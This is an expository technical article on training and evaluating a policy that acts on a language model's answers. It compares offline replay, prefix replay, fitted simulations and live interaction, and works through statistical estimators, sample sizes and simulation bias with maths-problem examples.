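# Offline replay and online interaction in training a policy against a language model's responses

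## The policy, the responding model and the three sources of feedback

In most applications of language models, other software decides what goes into the prompt, whether the answer is good enough to pass on, and sometimes which of several models gets the question. Developers can write the rules for these decisions by hand, or have a program learn them through reinforcement learning, in which the program tries actions, gets a score for the results, and shifts towards the actions that scored well. The rule it learns is a *policy*, a mapping from what it has observed so far to the next action. The language model whose answers the policy acts on and learns from is the *responding model*.

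A developer can supply those answers by saving a stock of the responding model's answers beforehand and looking them up, by fitting a simulation to such a stock and using it in place of the model, or by calling the model itself throughout training. The choice affects the budget, since lookups cost almost nothing and live calls can cost a lot. It also affects what the developer can learn about the policy, because some facts about it are missing from the saved answers however many there are.

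### The loop

In each round, the policy observes a situation, such as a maths problem, and takes an action, such as choosing an instruction to put before the problem. The responding model generates an answer, and a scoring procedure gives that answer an *outcome*, such as correct or incorrect. If the exchange continues, the policy's next observation includes the answer, so the second situation depends on the first action and on what the model happened to generate. The *horizon* is the number of successive actions in one exchange. A problem with a horizon of one is called a one-step problem, and one with a longer horizon is called a multi-step problem.

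*Generator-Mediated Bandits* (Brooks, Durham and colleagues, 2025) describes this loop for health messages on mobile phones. At each time t, the agent observes a context X_t, picks one of K queries A_t, sends both to a text generator, delivers the resulting text G_t to a user and observes a reward Y_t. The query affects the reward only through the text, which the agent cannot control after sending the query. Randomness comes from both the generator, which can produce different texts for the same query, and the user, who can react differently to the same text. With maths problems and a fixed answer key, only the generator's randomness remains.

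Reinforcement learning with language models often means training the language model itself. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes the language model in that set-up as the agent and its environment as an evaluator, usually a second model that imitates human ratings. *A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) gives a formal version. The state is the problem plus the tokens (word fragments) so far, s_h = (x, a_1, …, a_{h−1}), and each new token a_h is an action that the language model draws from its own policy. The next state is simply the text with that token added. When the policy instead acts on a separate responding model, each action is followed by an entire answer from that model. The developer may have no way to inspect the model and can learn its distribution of answers only by sampling, so it matters where the samples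 come from.

The policy and the responding model have different roles, but both can be language models. In *How to Train Your Advisor*, Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) train a small language model to write advice for each input. The advice goes into the prompt of a larger model, which they can reach only through a paid interface and do not train. Paul (2026), in *A Control System, a Dataset, and a Recipe*, uses a much simpler policy, which picks one of 729 configurations for a model whose weights stay fixed. Each configuration combines six settings, including prompt style, planning and verification, with three possible values each.

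Several applications follow this same loop. In model routing, the policy sends each query to the most suitable of several models, sometimes taking price into account. In prompt selection, the policy picks the instruction, examples or advice that the responding model sees. In goal-directed dialogue, the policy chooses what to say at each turn to reach a goal. This policy is often a language model itself, and it talks with either a person or a language model playing the part of a person.

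### A pool of 12,000 answers

Suppose a developer wants a policy that chooses one of three instructions for each of 200 maths problems: answer directly, reason step by step, or write a plan first. Before training, she sends every problem with every instruction to the responding model 20 times, marks the 200 × 3 × 20 = 12,000 responses, and saves the responses and marks. A fixed store of responses and outcomes collected before training is a *recorded outcome pool*. Hers is also a *full-outcome table* because she tried every action on every input. The table has 600 cells, one for each pair of problem and instruction, with 20 marks in each.

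*Offline replay* means training or scoring a policy by looking up these marks, with no new call to the responding model. When the policy π picks instruction a for problem x, the program opens cell (x, a) and draws one of the 20 marks, or takes their average p̂(x, a). If 13 of the 20 answers were correct, p̂ is 0.65. The score of the whole policy is the average over the problems:

V̂(π) = (1/200) · Σₓ p̂(x, π(x))

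Any rule for choosing among the three instructions can get a score this way, including one devised after the developer made the recordings.

Even here, looking up an outcome differs from regenerating it. A lookup returns the answer the model gave on the day of recording, while a new call makes the model answer again, perhaps differently. For a one-step problem, the gap is modest as long as the model and its settings have not changed, because the new answer comes from the same distribution as the 20 stored ones. The gap matters more when few responses are stored for each model and prompt. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran 20 small models on 11,480 prompts and stored 229,600 responses, one for each model and prompt. A lookup in such a table returns the same mark every time, so it can't show whether a correct answer was a lucky guess or one the model can give reliably.

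Records that nobody planned as an experiment have more gaps. If a service had met the 200 problems in daily use and answered each once, with one instruction, its record would hold 200 marks and 400 empty cells. Such a record is a *partial log*, and the policy that chose the instructions is its *behaviour policy*. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) deals with the same kind of gap in a log from Yahoo's front page, which recorded whether a reader clicked on the displayed article but nothing about the articles that weren't displayed. If the behaviour policy always asked for step-by-step reasoning on geometry, the log contains no direct answers to geometry problems, so a lookup cannot score a policy that would ask for them. To avoid this, the log needs *coverage*, which means that it contains every action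 the new policy would take in each situation. If the log has coverage and the behaviour policy chose at random, statistical estimators can recover the new policy's score from a partial log.

Some researchers hide part of a full table of scores from the learner. *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (2025) starts from benchmark logs with scores for every candidate model and shows the learner only the score of the model it chose. *OrcaRouter* (2026) reports replay under the same restriction, along with a diagnostic fit on the complete table. The restriction imitates deployment, where a router normally sees one answer per question. It also makes the word "online" ambiguous. The pipeline in *Reward-Based Online LLM Routing via NeuralUCB* (2026) simulates an "online environment" by replaying the tables of *RouterBench* (2024), a store of responses from eleven models. "Online" there means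 that the learner updates as prompts arrive, even though no model generates new responses.

### The second step

The policy can also make a second decision after reading the first answer: whether to accept it, retry, or ask the responding model for a check. The horizon is then two, and the situation at the second step consists of the problem, the instruction and the answer received. In a closely related variant of Asawa and colleagues' method, the adviser reads the larger model's first attempt before writing its advice. *Strategic Scaling of Test-Time Compute* (2025) also treats a related decision, how much further computation to spend on each question, as a learning problem.

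Accepting an answer is easy to replay because its mark is in the pool. Whether a retry can be replayed depends on the prompt the policy sends. If the policy resends the original prompt without mentioning the first answer, any of the other 19 answers in the cell is a fair substitute for a new one. If the retry prompt quotes the first answer and adds that it may be wrong, the pool contains no response to it, because the developer never sent that prompt. Checks can't be replayed either, because each check request contains the answer to be checked. The 12,000 stored answers would require 12,000 requests, and the responding model has received none of them.

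She could record those as well. At 20 generations per request, the checks would need 240,000 more calls, and the retries that quote the first answer would need another 240,000. A third step with the same two options would start from those 480,000 exchanges and need 19.2 million calls. The table grows forty-fold with each step, and if the action is free text, like the adviser's advice, no finite table could cover every possible action.

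One shortcut is to take a stored outcome from elsewhere and treat it as what would have followed the policy's action. Gonuguntla (2026), in *The Replay Gap*, spells out the assumption behind this. A lookup is sound for single questions, because the question does not depend on the policy's choice. But when an agent works through a task in many steps, the action at step k determines the observation at step k+1, so replaying the rest of an old run assumes that the rest would have happened anyway. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, give the example of a maths tutoring conversation. The tutor makes a small logical slip in an early turn, and a real student objects or gets confused. The recorded conversation, in which the tutor made no slip, contains neither that reaction nor any way of recovering from it.

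*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes learning from a fixed record as answering "what if" questions. A new policy can beat the old one only by acting differently in some situations, and the record contains less evidence about what happens when it does. Acting differently also produces *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations in the training data and those the policy meets in use. Suppose the developer does have some recorded checks, from an older policy that always asked for step-by-step reasoning. A new policy that favours direct answers will read numbers with no working at its second step, but the old checks are all of long derivations.

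### Continuing a record, imitating it, or calling the model

*Prefix replay* falls between offline replay and online interaction. The developer keeps a recorded conversation up to some turn, discards the rest and has a live model generate what follows. For the check, she would take a stored problem, instruction and first answer, append the request and send it all to the live model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, use the technique to anticipate how an unreleased model will behave. They sample user turns from conversations with an earlier model, keep each conversation through the sampled turn, and have the new model write the next response. They call this a single-turn approximation because it may miss how a user and the new model would adapt to each other over several turns.

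A *branching rollout* is a live run that restarts from a chosen point of an earlier run with one thing changed. It holds the past fixed and varies the next move, which an ordinary live run cannot do. When the earlier turns had side effects, restoring their text is not enough to restart the run. Gonuguntla's agents repair software by typing commands, so each restart creates a fresh copy of the environment and re-runs the recorded commands before a model takes over. In each pair of restarts, a different model continues one and the original model continues the other for comparison, because two live continuations can diverge by chance.

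A *fitted simulation* is a statistical or language model, estimated or prompted from recorded responses, that produces responses or outcomes in place of the live system. The simplest one for the example is a weighted coin for each cell, which comes up correct with probability p̂(x, a). A more ambitious one predicts the mark from features of the problem, so it can also make a prediction for problem 201. Simulating the second step requires a figure for how often a check repairs a wrong answer. The pool contains no checks, so that figure must come from an assumption, a few trial calls, or another language model's imitation. The 2010 work on news recommendation warned that simulators take effort to build and carry modelling bias, meaning errors from the builder's simplifications. For dialogue, Wang and colleagues distinguish a language model that is only prompted to play the user from one trained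 further on real users' turns.

*Live interaction* means sending the policy's own actions to the responding model and learning from what it returns. When the adviser is trained, the small model samples several pieces of advice for an input, the larger model answers with each piece in turn, and the scores of those answers determine the update. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction between an online agent, which acts on the true system and sees each consequence, and an offline agent, which has only a static set of earlier runs.

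Offline and live learning can be combined. Brooks and colleagues point out that a developer can query the text generator many times in advance without sending any messages to users. She can then estimate offline which messages each query tends to produce, and use live learning only for the users' reactions.

For the two-step policy in the example, the options divide up roughly like this:

| Feedback | A question it suits | What it leaves open |
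| --- | --- | --- |
| Offline replay | Which choice of instructions gets the most of these 200 problems right at the first attempt? | Anything that depends on a prompt nobody sent |
| Prefix replay | How often does a check repair this particular wrong answer? | How often the new policy would arrive at that answer |
| Fitted simulation | Which follow-up rule is best if checks repair 30% of wrong answers? | Whether they do |
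| Live interaction | How many problems does the complete policy get right with the present model? | How it would do after the model changes |

### Reasons for replay and for live calls

The obvious argument for replay is that it saves money. Building the tables in *LLMRouterBench* took $2,771.84 in API fees, including about $500 for language models that judged the answers, and roughly 1,000 GPU hours. That was a one-time expense, and other researchers can now test a router on the tables without running a model. Asawa and colleagues estimate that training live against a strong commercial model would cost thousands of dollars, because 200 examples, 20 passes and 8 samples per example on each pass require 32,000 calls. They trained with a cheaper responding model instead.

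Paul's local model ran about 2.7 episodes a minute however many jobs ran at once, so 12,000 episodes would take about three days. After finding a mistake in the token counts, Paul re-ran the full set of experiments at almost no cost because the software had cached the earlier responses. The cache had also caused the mistake, because cached responses came without usage figures and the first version of the accounting counted them as zero tokens. A pool used to study price or delay has to store both alongside the mark.

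Replay also gives every policy the same data, whereas measurements from a live service drift over time, which makes two tests hard to compare. Replay does not affect users either. The researchers at Yahoo worried that a poor algorithm would worsen the page for readers, and Levine and colleagues give the more serious example of medical treatment, where deploying a partly trained policy would be unacceptable.

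Live calls are worth making where the record has no data. As Levine and colleagues note, an algorithm that has only a fixed dataset can't explore, so if the good actions are absent from the dataset, it may never find them. A live policy can try a fourth instruction, or see how the model responds to a check of a bare number. It also gets its responses from the current model. Paul's deployment recipe includes periodic offline replay, both to check for drift and to give the policy a head start after a model upgrade. The head start makes sense, but replay can't detect drift, because the stored marks don't change when the model does. To detect it, the developer with the 12,000 answers would have to send some of her 600 prompts again and compare the new results with the stored ones.

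## Statistical theory: what recorded and live responses can establish

The score in the developer's table is an estimate, and its precision depends on what she wants it to describe. She may want the policy's success rate on these 200 problems alone, or on a much larger supply from which she drew them at random, such as everything a school's pupils might ask. The same 12,000 marks give a much more precise estimate for the 200 problems than for the larger supply.

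### A fixed policy and a complete table

Suppose she chose a policy π before looking at the marks. Let p(x, a) be the probability that the responding model answers problem x correctly under instruction a. Each of the 20 marks in the cell is a separate draw with that probability, so their average p̂(x, a) is *unbiased*, meaning its expected value equals the quantity it estimates. If the 200 problems are a random sample of the supply, the average over them is also unbiased for the supply.

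This holds only for the population she sampled from and the model version and settings that produced the answers. It also fails if she chose π because it scored well on these same marks, since the highest of many scores is partly due to luck.

The size of the error comes from two kinds of variation. Some problems are harder than others, and the model's answers to a single problem vary from one call to the next. With m problems and n generations for each,

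Var(V̂) = (between-problem variance)/m + (within-problem variance)/(mn)

For a policy that gets 60% of answers right, the two variances add up to 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, because every mark is 0 or 1. Suppose that 0.10 of this lies between problems and 0.14 within them. With m = 200 problems and n = 20 answers per problem, the variance of the score is 0.0005 + 0.000035, so the standard error is about 2.3 percentage points. It would be 3.5 points with one answer per problem and 2.2 with unlimited answers, so most of the benefit of repeated sampling comes from the first few answers. The score of one policy uses 4,000 of the stored answers. If the developer had instead collected one answer to each of 4,000 different problems, the standard error would have been 0.8 points.

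If she cares only about these 200 problems and doesn't need to generalise to others, the between-problem term drops out and the standard error is about 0.6 points.

A comparison between two policies is more precise than either score alone, since both policies face the same problems and much of the variation in difficulty cancels. Suppose the policies choose different instructions on every problem, and the gap between their true success probabilities has a standard deviation of 15 points across problems. The standard error of the average gap is then √(0.0225/200 + 0.28/4,000), or 1.4 points. If each policy were tested on a separate set of 200 problems, the standard error would be 3.3 points.

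### Matching a partial log

Li and colleagues developed the replay method to score policies on partial logs like the one from Yahoo's front page. It requires a behaviour policy that chose among the K available actions uniformly at random. The program then works through the log:

1. It reads the next event, which consists of a situation, the action taken and the outcome.
2. It computes the action that the new policy would take in that situation.
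3. If the two actions match, it keeps the event and adds the outcome to a running total. If they differ, it discards the event and leaves the policy unchanged.
4. At the end it divides the total by the number of events kept.

The method works because the logged action was chosen uniformly at random, without regard to the problem or its outcome. In every situation, it has a 1/K chance of matching the new policy's choice. The kept events are therefore a random sample of all the situations, each with the outcome of the action the new policy would have chosen. Without random choice, the sample can be biased. For example, if the behaviour policy had chosen the step-by-step instruction mainly on hard problems, the matches for that instruction would be mostly hard problems, and a new policy that often chooses it would look worse than it is.

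Replay needs a lot of data, because keeping T events takes KT logged events on average when there are K equally likely actions. With three instructions, a random log of 12,000 problems leaves about 4,000 matches, but with the 729 configurations in Paul's experiments it would leave about 16. For a fixed policy with success rate g and a log of L events, Li and colleagues show that the error is of the order √(Kg/L). Replay also works when the logged actions were random but not equally likely, if the program discards some matches to restore the right proportions, which takes even more data.

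Replay did well, with some qualifications, when tested on Yahoo's traffic. Over ten days in November 2009, Yahoo showed randomly chosen articles to one group of visitors, while a deployed algorithm chose the articles for another. The random group produced about 40 million events, with about 20 articles available at any time. Li and colleagues replayed the algorithm on the random log and compared its click rates there with its live ones. The daily rates were very close, and the error shrank roughly with the square root of the number of matches, as expected from theory.

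The comparison of replayed and live click rates at Yahoo counted a visitor's consecutive views of the same article as one, because repeat views happened mostly in the deployed group. Yahoo also had business rules that forced certain articles onto the page, and the log did not include them. Replayed and live click rates therefore differed by a factor that changed from day to day but was about the same for different algorithms, so the replay could still compare algorithms. Its absolute click rates, however, described a page without the business rules.

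Choosing actions at random for live users is expensive for a business. *Productization Challenges of Contextual Multi-Armed Bandits* (Abensur, Lempel and colleagues, 2019) describes a variant of replay that their company, Outbrain, uses to choose the layout of recommendation panels on websites. When the new policy picks an action, the program draws a stored outcome of that action, recorded in the same kind of situation at around the same time. This avoids waiting for a match, but it assumes that those outcomes are interchangeable. That assumption is fair for a language model that received an identical prompt several times, but the method doesn't help with problems that appear in the log only once.

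### Replaying a policy that learns

A score for a finished policy doesn't show how the policy would have improved as it gained experience. Mandel, Liu and colleagues (2016) explain in *Offline Evaluation of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* why the usual split into training and test data doesn't show this either. A learner trained on 70% of a record has learned from data collected by another policy. If it had run live, it would have collected different data, depending on how it balanced trying new actions against repeating good ones.

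The replay method deals with this in one-step problems. The learner updates after each kept event, and the updated policy then chooses an action for the next event. Li and colleagues prove that every possible sequence of kept events is exactly as likely under replay as in live use, so an average over many replays is correct. A single replay can still be far off, however long it runs. They give the example of an algorithm that tosses a coin in the first round, then always takes an action with a reward of 1 if it lands heads, or an action with a reward of 0 if it lands tails. Its expected reward per round is 0.5, but every run averages either 1 or 0. When they replayed three ordinary algorithms 100 times on random halves of a log, the results varied much less, with standard deviations of at most 2.4% of the mean. A policy that commits early to whatever worked first is closer to the coin-toss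 example, so a developer should replay it several times with the events in different orders.

For problems with several steps, Mandel and colleagues sort the record into queues, one for each combination of state and action. When the learner takes an action, the program removes the next stored outcome and the state that followed it from the matching queue, and the learner continues from that state. If the state contains everything relevant to what happens next, each step has the same distribution as it would in live interaction. The replay stops when the matching queue is empty.

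Stopping a replay when its data run out introduces another bias. Suppose the behaviour policy chose action A 99% of the time and the learner chooses it half the time. Replays in which the learner picks the rare action B soon run out of data, so the replays that last are mostly those with A, and if A earns higher rewards, the later averages are too high. Mandel and colleagues' method of accepting or rejecting whole episodes at a constant rate can remove this bias. When they tried it on data from 11,550 players of an educational game about fractions, it typically accepted hardly any episodes unless the episodes were very short. A later version of their step-by-step method, in *Towards Data-Driven Offline Simulations for Online Reinforcement Learning* (2022), stores the behaviour policy's probabilities with every record, so the log can come from a policy that changed during data collection.

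When replay runs out of data, the gap in the record is at least visible. On a small test problem with 100 recorded transitions, Mandel and colleagues also fitted a simulation to the record and ran the learner in it. The simulation never ran out of data, but it made the learner appear to improve much faster than it really did.

These methods are hard to apply to conversations with a language model. The queues work only if states recur, but after one answer from the responding model, the state includes text that the model may never produce again. Matching whole exchanges doesn't require recurring states, but the logged choices must agree with the new policy at every step. If the logged choices were made uniformly at random from three options per step, they match a fixed policy in an average of one in 9 two-step exchanges and one in 59,049 ten-step exchanges.

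### Weighting a log

Instead of discarding events that don't match, the developer can give each event a weight. In *inverse propensity weighting*, also known as importance sampling, the weight compares how likely the new policy π and the behaviour policy π₀ were to take the logged action:

wᵢ = π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / π₀(aᵢ | xᵢ)

The estimate is the average of weight times outcome over the N events, (1/N) Σ wᵢrᵢ, where wᵢ = π(aᵢ | xᵢ)/π₀(aᵢ | xᵢ). It is unbiased because the behaviour policy takes action a with probability π₀(a | x), and multiplying by the weight gives π(a | x), the probability that the new policy would take it. This requires the behaviour policy's probabilities to have been saved, and it requires coverage, meaning that the behaviour policy sometimes takes every action the new policy might take. Without coverage, the estimate can be wrong with no sign of a problem. For example, if the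 behaviour policy never asked for a direct answer, a policy that always does has a weight of zero on every event, so its estimated success rate is zero whatever its true rate.

The *self-normalised* form divides by the sum of the weights instead of by N: Σ wᵢrᵢ / Σ wᵢ. This introduces a small bias but keeps the estimate within the range of the outcomes. The *doubly robust* estimator adds a model m̂(x, a) that predicts the outcome, and uses the weights only to correct the model's errors:

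V̂ = (1/N) Σ [ Σₐ π(a | xᵢ) m̂(xᵢ, a) + wᵢ (rᵢ − m̂(xᵢ, aᵢ)) ]

The estimate is correct on average if either the probabilities or the model is right. The correction removes the model's errors on average when the probabilities are right. If the model is right, its errors already average zero, so bad weights don't bias the estimate.

Suppose a behaviour policy asked for a plan first with probability 0.1, and the developer wants to score a policy that always asks for one. Her log has 20 events. Three of them used the plan instruction, by chance one more than expected, and two of those three answers were correct. These three events each have weight 1/0.1 = 10, and the other 17 have weight zero.

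| Estimator | Calculation | Estimated success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inverse propensity weighting | (10 + 10 + 0)/20 | 100% |
| Self-normalised | 20/30 | 67% |
| Doubly robust, with a model that always predicts 0.6 | 0.6 + (4 + 4 − 6)/20 | 70% |

If all three answers had been correct, the plain weighted estimate would have been 150%. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) has an exercise about the same effect. When a log records choices among K equally likely actions, weighting expands the range of rewards from [0, 1] to [0, K], so an algorithm that learns from the weighted rewards has to allow for larger variation.

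The *effective sample size*, (Σ wᵢ)²/Σ wᵢ², measures how many events really contribute. Here it is 30²/300 = 3. When the weights average 1, as they do in expectation, it is roughly N divided by the average squared weight.

### Long exchanges and free text

In an exchange with several steps, the weight is the product of the ratios at each step. The responding model's probabilities cancel because the same model answers under either policy. The developer can therefore weight a whole conversation without knowing how the model generates text. The probabilities no longer cancel if the model has changed since the recording.

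The variance of a product of ratios grows very quickly with the number of steps. Suppose the behaviour policy chose between two options with equal probability at each step, and the new policy favours one of them 72% of the time. The squared ratio then averages about 1.2. Over two steps the average squared weight is 1.44, and the effective sample size is still about 70% of the log. Over 50 independent steps the average is 1.2⁵⁰, or about 9,100, so a log of 10,000 exchanges has an effective sample size of about one. The exchange with the most weight is usually one in which the behaviour policy happened to do what the new policy would have done at nearly every step. The estimate is still unbiased, but only because a rare huge weight makes up for many estimates that are far too low.

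Thomas and Brunskill (2016), in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, describe importance sampling as unbiased but typically high in variance when the horizon is long. They propose an alternative that includes an extension of the doubly robust estimator. In their experiments, the alternative's mean squared error was often orders of magnitude lower than that of existing methods. Mandel and colleagues consider plain importance weighting unusable for evaluating a learner over hundreds of steps.

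Free text has this problem within a single step. An adviser that writes 100 tokens of advice makes 100 choices in a row, and the probability of the whole text is the product of their probabilities. At the same 1.2 per token, the average squared weight would be about 83 million. The log will almost never contain the advice that the new adviser would write. If the logged advice came from a commercial model, the developer may not be able to obtain its probabilities. A policy that picks one of three instructions avoids this problem because its weights involve only the choice of instruction, however long the answers are.

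### Measurements on language models

In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) tested how badly free text affects these estimators. They took 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people chat with anonymous models, and collected answers from five set-ups. The behaviour policy was a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. The other four were the same model with a different random seed, the same model with a changed system prompt, a larger Llama model, and a model that gave deliberately unhelpful answers. Each action is an entire answer, as with the adviser that writes free text. GPT-5 graded every answer in place of expensive human graders, and a much smaller model, about sixteen times cheaper, served as the cheap judge.

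With five set-ups there are ten pairs to put in order, and guessing would get half of them right. Averaged over different amounts of data, the estimators did as follows:

| Estimator | New answers from the set-up it scores | Pairs in the right order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-normalised weighting | No | 38% |
| Weighting with stabilised weights | No | 47% |
| Doubly robust, stabilised weights | Yes | 94% |
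| Cheap judge, corrected with some GPT-5 grades | Yes | 94% |

Stabilising the weights, which smooths out their extremes, raised the effective sample size from under 1% of the log to over 80%, but the ranking was still no better than a guess. Landesberg and Narayan had expected stabilisation to work, and they attribute its failure to poor coverage. For the three set-ups that really differed from the behaviour policy, only 19% to 49% of the logged answers fell in the region where the new set-up's typical answers lie. They prove a lower limit on the standard error that grows as this share shrinks, whatever the weights. More simply, an effective sample size near 100% means the weights are nearly equal, so the weighted average is close to the behaviour policy's own score, whichever set-up it is supposed to describe.

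Some of the failure came from the computed probabilities of the answers, which were evidently unreliable, possibly because the software split the text into tokens differently when scoring it. The rerun of the same model should have had an effective sample size near 100% before any smoothing, but it had 26%. A developer with exact probabilities would get better estimates than these, but the lack of coverage would remain.

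Both methods that did well used new answers from each set-up. Landesberg and Narayan point out that generating text is usually cheap and expert grading is expensive, whereas classical theory assumes that running the new policy is impossible or dangerous. They recommend generating new answers, scoring them all with a cheap judge, and paying for expert grades on a small share to correct the judge's scale. With expert grades on 5% of the answers, this put 99% of pairs in the right order at one fourteenth of the cost of grading everything. For a fixed budget of expert grades, they advise spreading them over more prompts, much as the developer does better with more problems than with more answers to each.

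The correction can fail when a policy changes the style of the answers. A correction learned on the behaviour policy's answers overrated the unhelpful set-up by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, though that set-up still came last. Landesberg and Narayan suggest checking each policy with 50 to 200 expert grades of its own answers. The developer with the maths problems has an answer key, so she can grade for free and skip the judge.

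*OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) reuses human grades of an older model's answers when a newer model's answers are ungraded. It weights the old answers by meaning instead of by probability ratios. A second model turns each prompt and answer into a list of numbers, so that similar texts get similar lists, and the method finds the weights that make the old answers, taken together, resemble the new ones as closely as possible. Small language models then grade the new answers, and the method uses the weighted human grades to correct their errors, as in the doubly robust formula.

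Xiang and colleagues measured how far each method's estimated win rate was from the true one. For GPT-4 on data from Chatbot Arena, importance sampling was off by 41 points, the doubly robust estimator by 9 and the new method by 5. For GPT-3.5, the errors were 27, 7 and 1. The researchers had no access to the models' probabilities, so they approximated the ratios with a classifier, and some of the 41-point error may come from that approximation. The new method's advantage was less certain on RewardBench 2, where its results varied between repetitions by nearly as much as its average error. When the researchers replaced the lists of numbers with word counts, the doubly robust estimator won one of the four comparisons on Chatbot Arena and tied another.

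The method also assumes that texts with similar meanings get similar grading errors. That is plausible for general quality but less so for a maths answer, where one wrong digit changes the mark but hardly changes the meaning. Xiang and colleagues evaluate only single answers and leave multi-turn conversations to future work.

### Live runs

A live run needs no weights, and the average outcome over independent exchanges is unbiased at any horizon. Its variance also doesn't multiply with the number of steps, and for a success-or-failure outcome it is at most 0.25 per exchange. In the 50-step example, one live exchange gives as precise an estimate as about 9,100 logged ones.

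*Efficient Policy Evaluation with Offline Data Informed Behavior Policy Design* (2023) notes that policies that do well on recorded data may disappoint in use, so researchers still rely on live runs to compare algorithms and tune their settings. It proposes using the recorded data to plan the live test. The method learns from this data which actions the test should take more often, then weights the live outcomes to correct for the extra sampling. If this is done exactly, the resulting estimate is unbiased and never has higher variance than one from simply running the policy.

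Data from live training are harder to interpret than data from a live test, because the policy decides what to try next based on what it has seen. Suppose an instruction succeeds 60% of the time. The policy tries it once, drops it if the answer is wrong, and tries it a second time if the answer is right. The recorded success rate is then 0 with probability 0.40, one half with probability 0.24 and 1 with probability 0.36, so its expected value is 48%. The average is too low because a first failure ends the sampling, while a first success leads to another trial that may lower the recorded rate. In *contextual*, a description of software for testing such learners, van Emden and Kaptein (2018) mention the opposite danger, that a player who tries every slot machine once and stays with the best may be following a fluke.

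Weighting can correct the averages if the learner keeps choosing every instruction with some known probability. But the weights grow as that probability shrinks, as they do with logged data.

A training curve has other flaws as evidence. Each point averages outcomes from a policy that was still changing, and some of those outcomes came from actions it took only to explore. The policy has often already practised on the same problems. If the developer keeps the version with the highest point on the curve, she is partly selecting for luck. To find out how good that version is, she has to freeze it and run it on new problems.

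Freezing a learner during a test defeats the purpose if it will keep learning in use. Abensur and colleagues describe two precautions for testing learners that continue to learn. Each competing learner should learn only from the outcomes of its own actions, so that it doesn't benefit from another's exploration. Evaluators should also allow for the fact that a trial on a small share of traffic understates a learner's performance, because it learns more slowly from less data.

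A live test of two frozen policies needs more exchanges than one might expect. The usual standard is a 5% chance of a false alarm when the policies are equally good, and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size. With success rates near 60% and a difference of 5 points, the number of independent trials for each policy is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.24 / 0.05² ≈ 1,500

where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% and 0.84 to the 80%. A difference of 2.5 points would take four times as many. At the 2.7 episodes a minute that Paul's local model managed, the 3,000 exchanges for both policies would take about 18 hours.

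Independent trials here means 1,500 different problems for each policy, with one exchange on each. The developer has only 200 problems, and running each seven or eight times wouldn't reduce the error that comes from differences between problems. She can compensate by running both policies on the same problems. If the true gap again has a standard deviation of 15 points across problems, ten runs of each problem under each policy, or 2,000 exchanges per policy, give a standard error of 1.6 points, just under the 1.8 that the test requires. If the gap varies more than that, she needs more problems.

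She should also fix these numbers before starting, since stopping as soon as one policy is ahead brings back the bias of adaptive sampling. She should run the two policies over the same period, in random order, because providers change the models they serve.

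## Statistical theory: how a simulation fitted to few responses goes wrong

If comparing two policies can take 3,000 live exchanges, training can take far more, because it compares many versions of a policy. A developer who can't run that many may fit a simulation to the responses she already has and train the policy against it. The simulation's output depends partly on those responses and partly on assumptions about everything they don't cover.

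### Four kinds of simulation

A simulation can resample stored responses, as offline replay does. This assumes that the 20 responses stored for a prompt contain everything the model might do, in the right proportions. It also provides no response to an action that nobody recorded.

A weighted coin keeps only a success probability. The developer can fit one coin for each cell, from 20 marks, or one for each instruction, from 4,000. Fitting one for each instruction assumes that the instruction works equally well on every problem, but it also gives a prediction for problems outside the record. Neither method can predict the results of a fourth instruction unless the developer supplies a figure, such as the average of the other three.

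A regression predicts the outcome from features, such as the topic of the problem or the length of the prompt. It can predict the outcome of any new action with those features, assuming that the recorded pattern continues and that the features include whatever matters. Wang (2026), in *A Stackelberg Framework for Resource-Aware LLM Agents*, fitted a regression at Tencent for a controller that decides how much conversation history, prompt detail and tool use to allow a language model. The dataset had 2,400 responses. On held-out data, the regression explained 91% of the variation in token counts but only 43% of the variation in quality. A policy trained on these predictions therefore learns from much more accurate estimates of token savings than of lost quality.

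The last kind is a language model that imitates the responses. It accepts any text, so every action gets a reply. If the developer only prompts it, she assumes that it already behaves much like the system it imitates. If she fine-tunes it, as Wang and colleagues do for simulated users, she adjusts it to make each recorded turn more probable given the conversation before it. The recorded conversations contain only the old policy's messages, so how the imitator replies to a new kind of message depends on how its training generalises, which the fit to the record doesn't measure. The reply will be fluent either way, so the developer can't tell from its fluency that the policy's messages no longer resemble the recorded ones.

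### Behaviours missing from the sample

Suppose the responding model refuses a certain prompt 5% of the time. The probability that 20 generations include no refusals is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. A simulation that resamples those 20 generations then gives refusals a probability of zero, and a policy trained on it gets no practice responding to them. For a behaviour that occurs 1% of the time, the probability that it is missing from the 20 is 0.99²⁰, or 82%. If it appears exactly once, the simulation produces it 5% of the time, five times its true rate.

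The developer therefore learns little from finding no refusals in 20 generations. Even a model that refuses 14% of the time would give that result about one time in twenty. To have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour at least once, the developer needs 59 generations if its frequency is 5% and 299 if it is 1%.

Pooling the cells helps estimate the overall rate. If the model refuses 1% of the time on every prompt, the 12,000 responses contain about 120 refusals, enough for a decent estimate. But those refusals fall in about 109 of the 600 cells, and the other 491 show none. The developer can remove the zeros by giving every cell a small probability of refusal, but this works only for behaviours she knows about, since she has to name a behaviour to add it.

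### Retries on problems of unequal difficulty

A simulation can also get the average right but be wrong about how outcomes depend on one another. Suppose the model solves half of the problems 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. A simulation that gives every problem the same 50% success rate matches the average, but it predicts that five tries will produce at least one correct answer with probability 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97%. The true probability, averaged over all problems, is 70%, because five tries almost always solve an easy problem but solve a hard one only 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, of the time.

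The coin is wrong because a first failure makes it likely that the problem is hard, so the next try will probably fail too. A policy trained with the coin would retry when it should pass the question to a stronger model.

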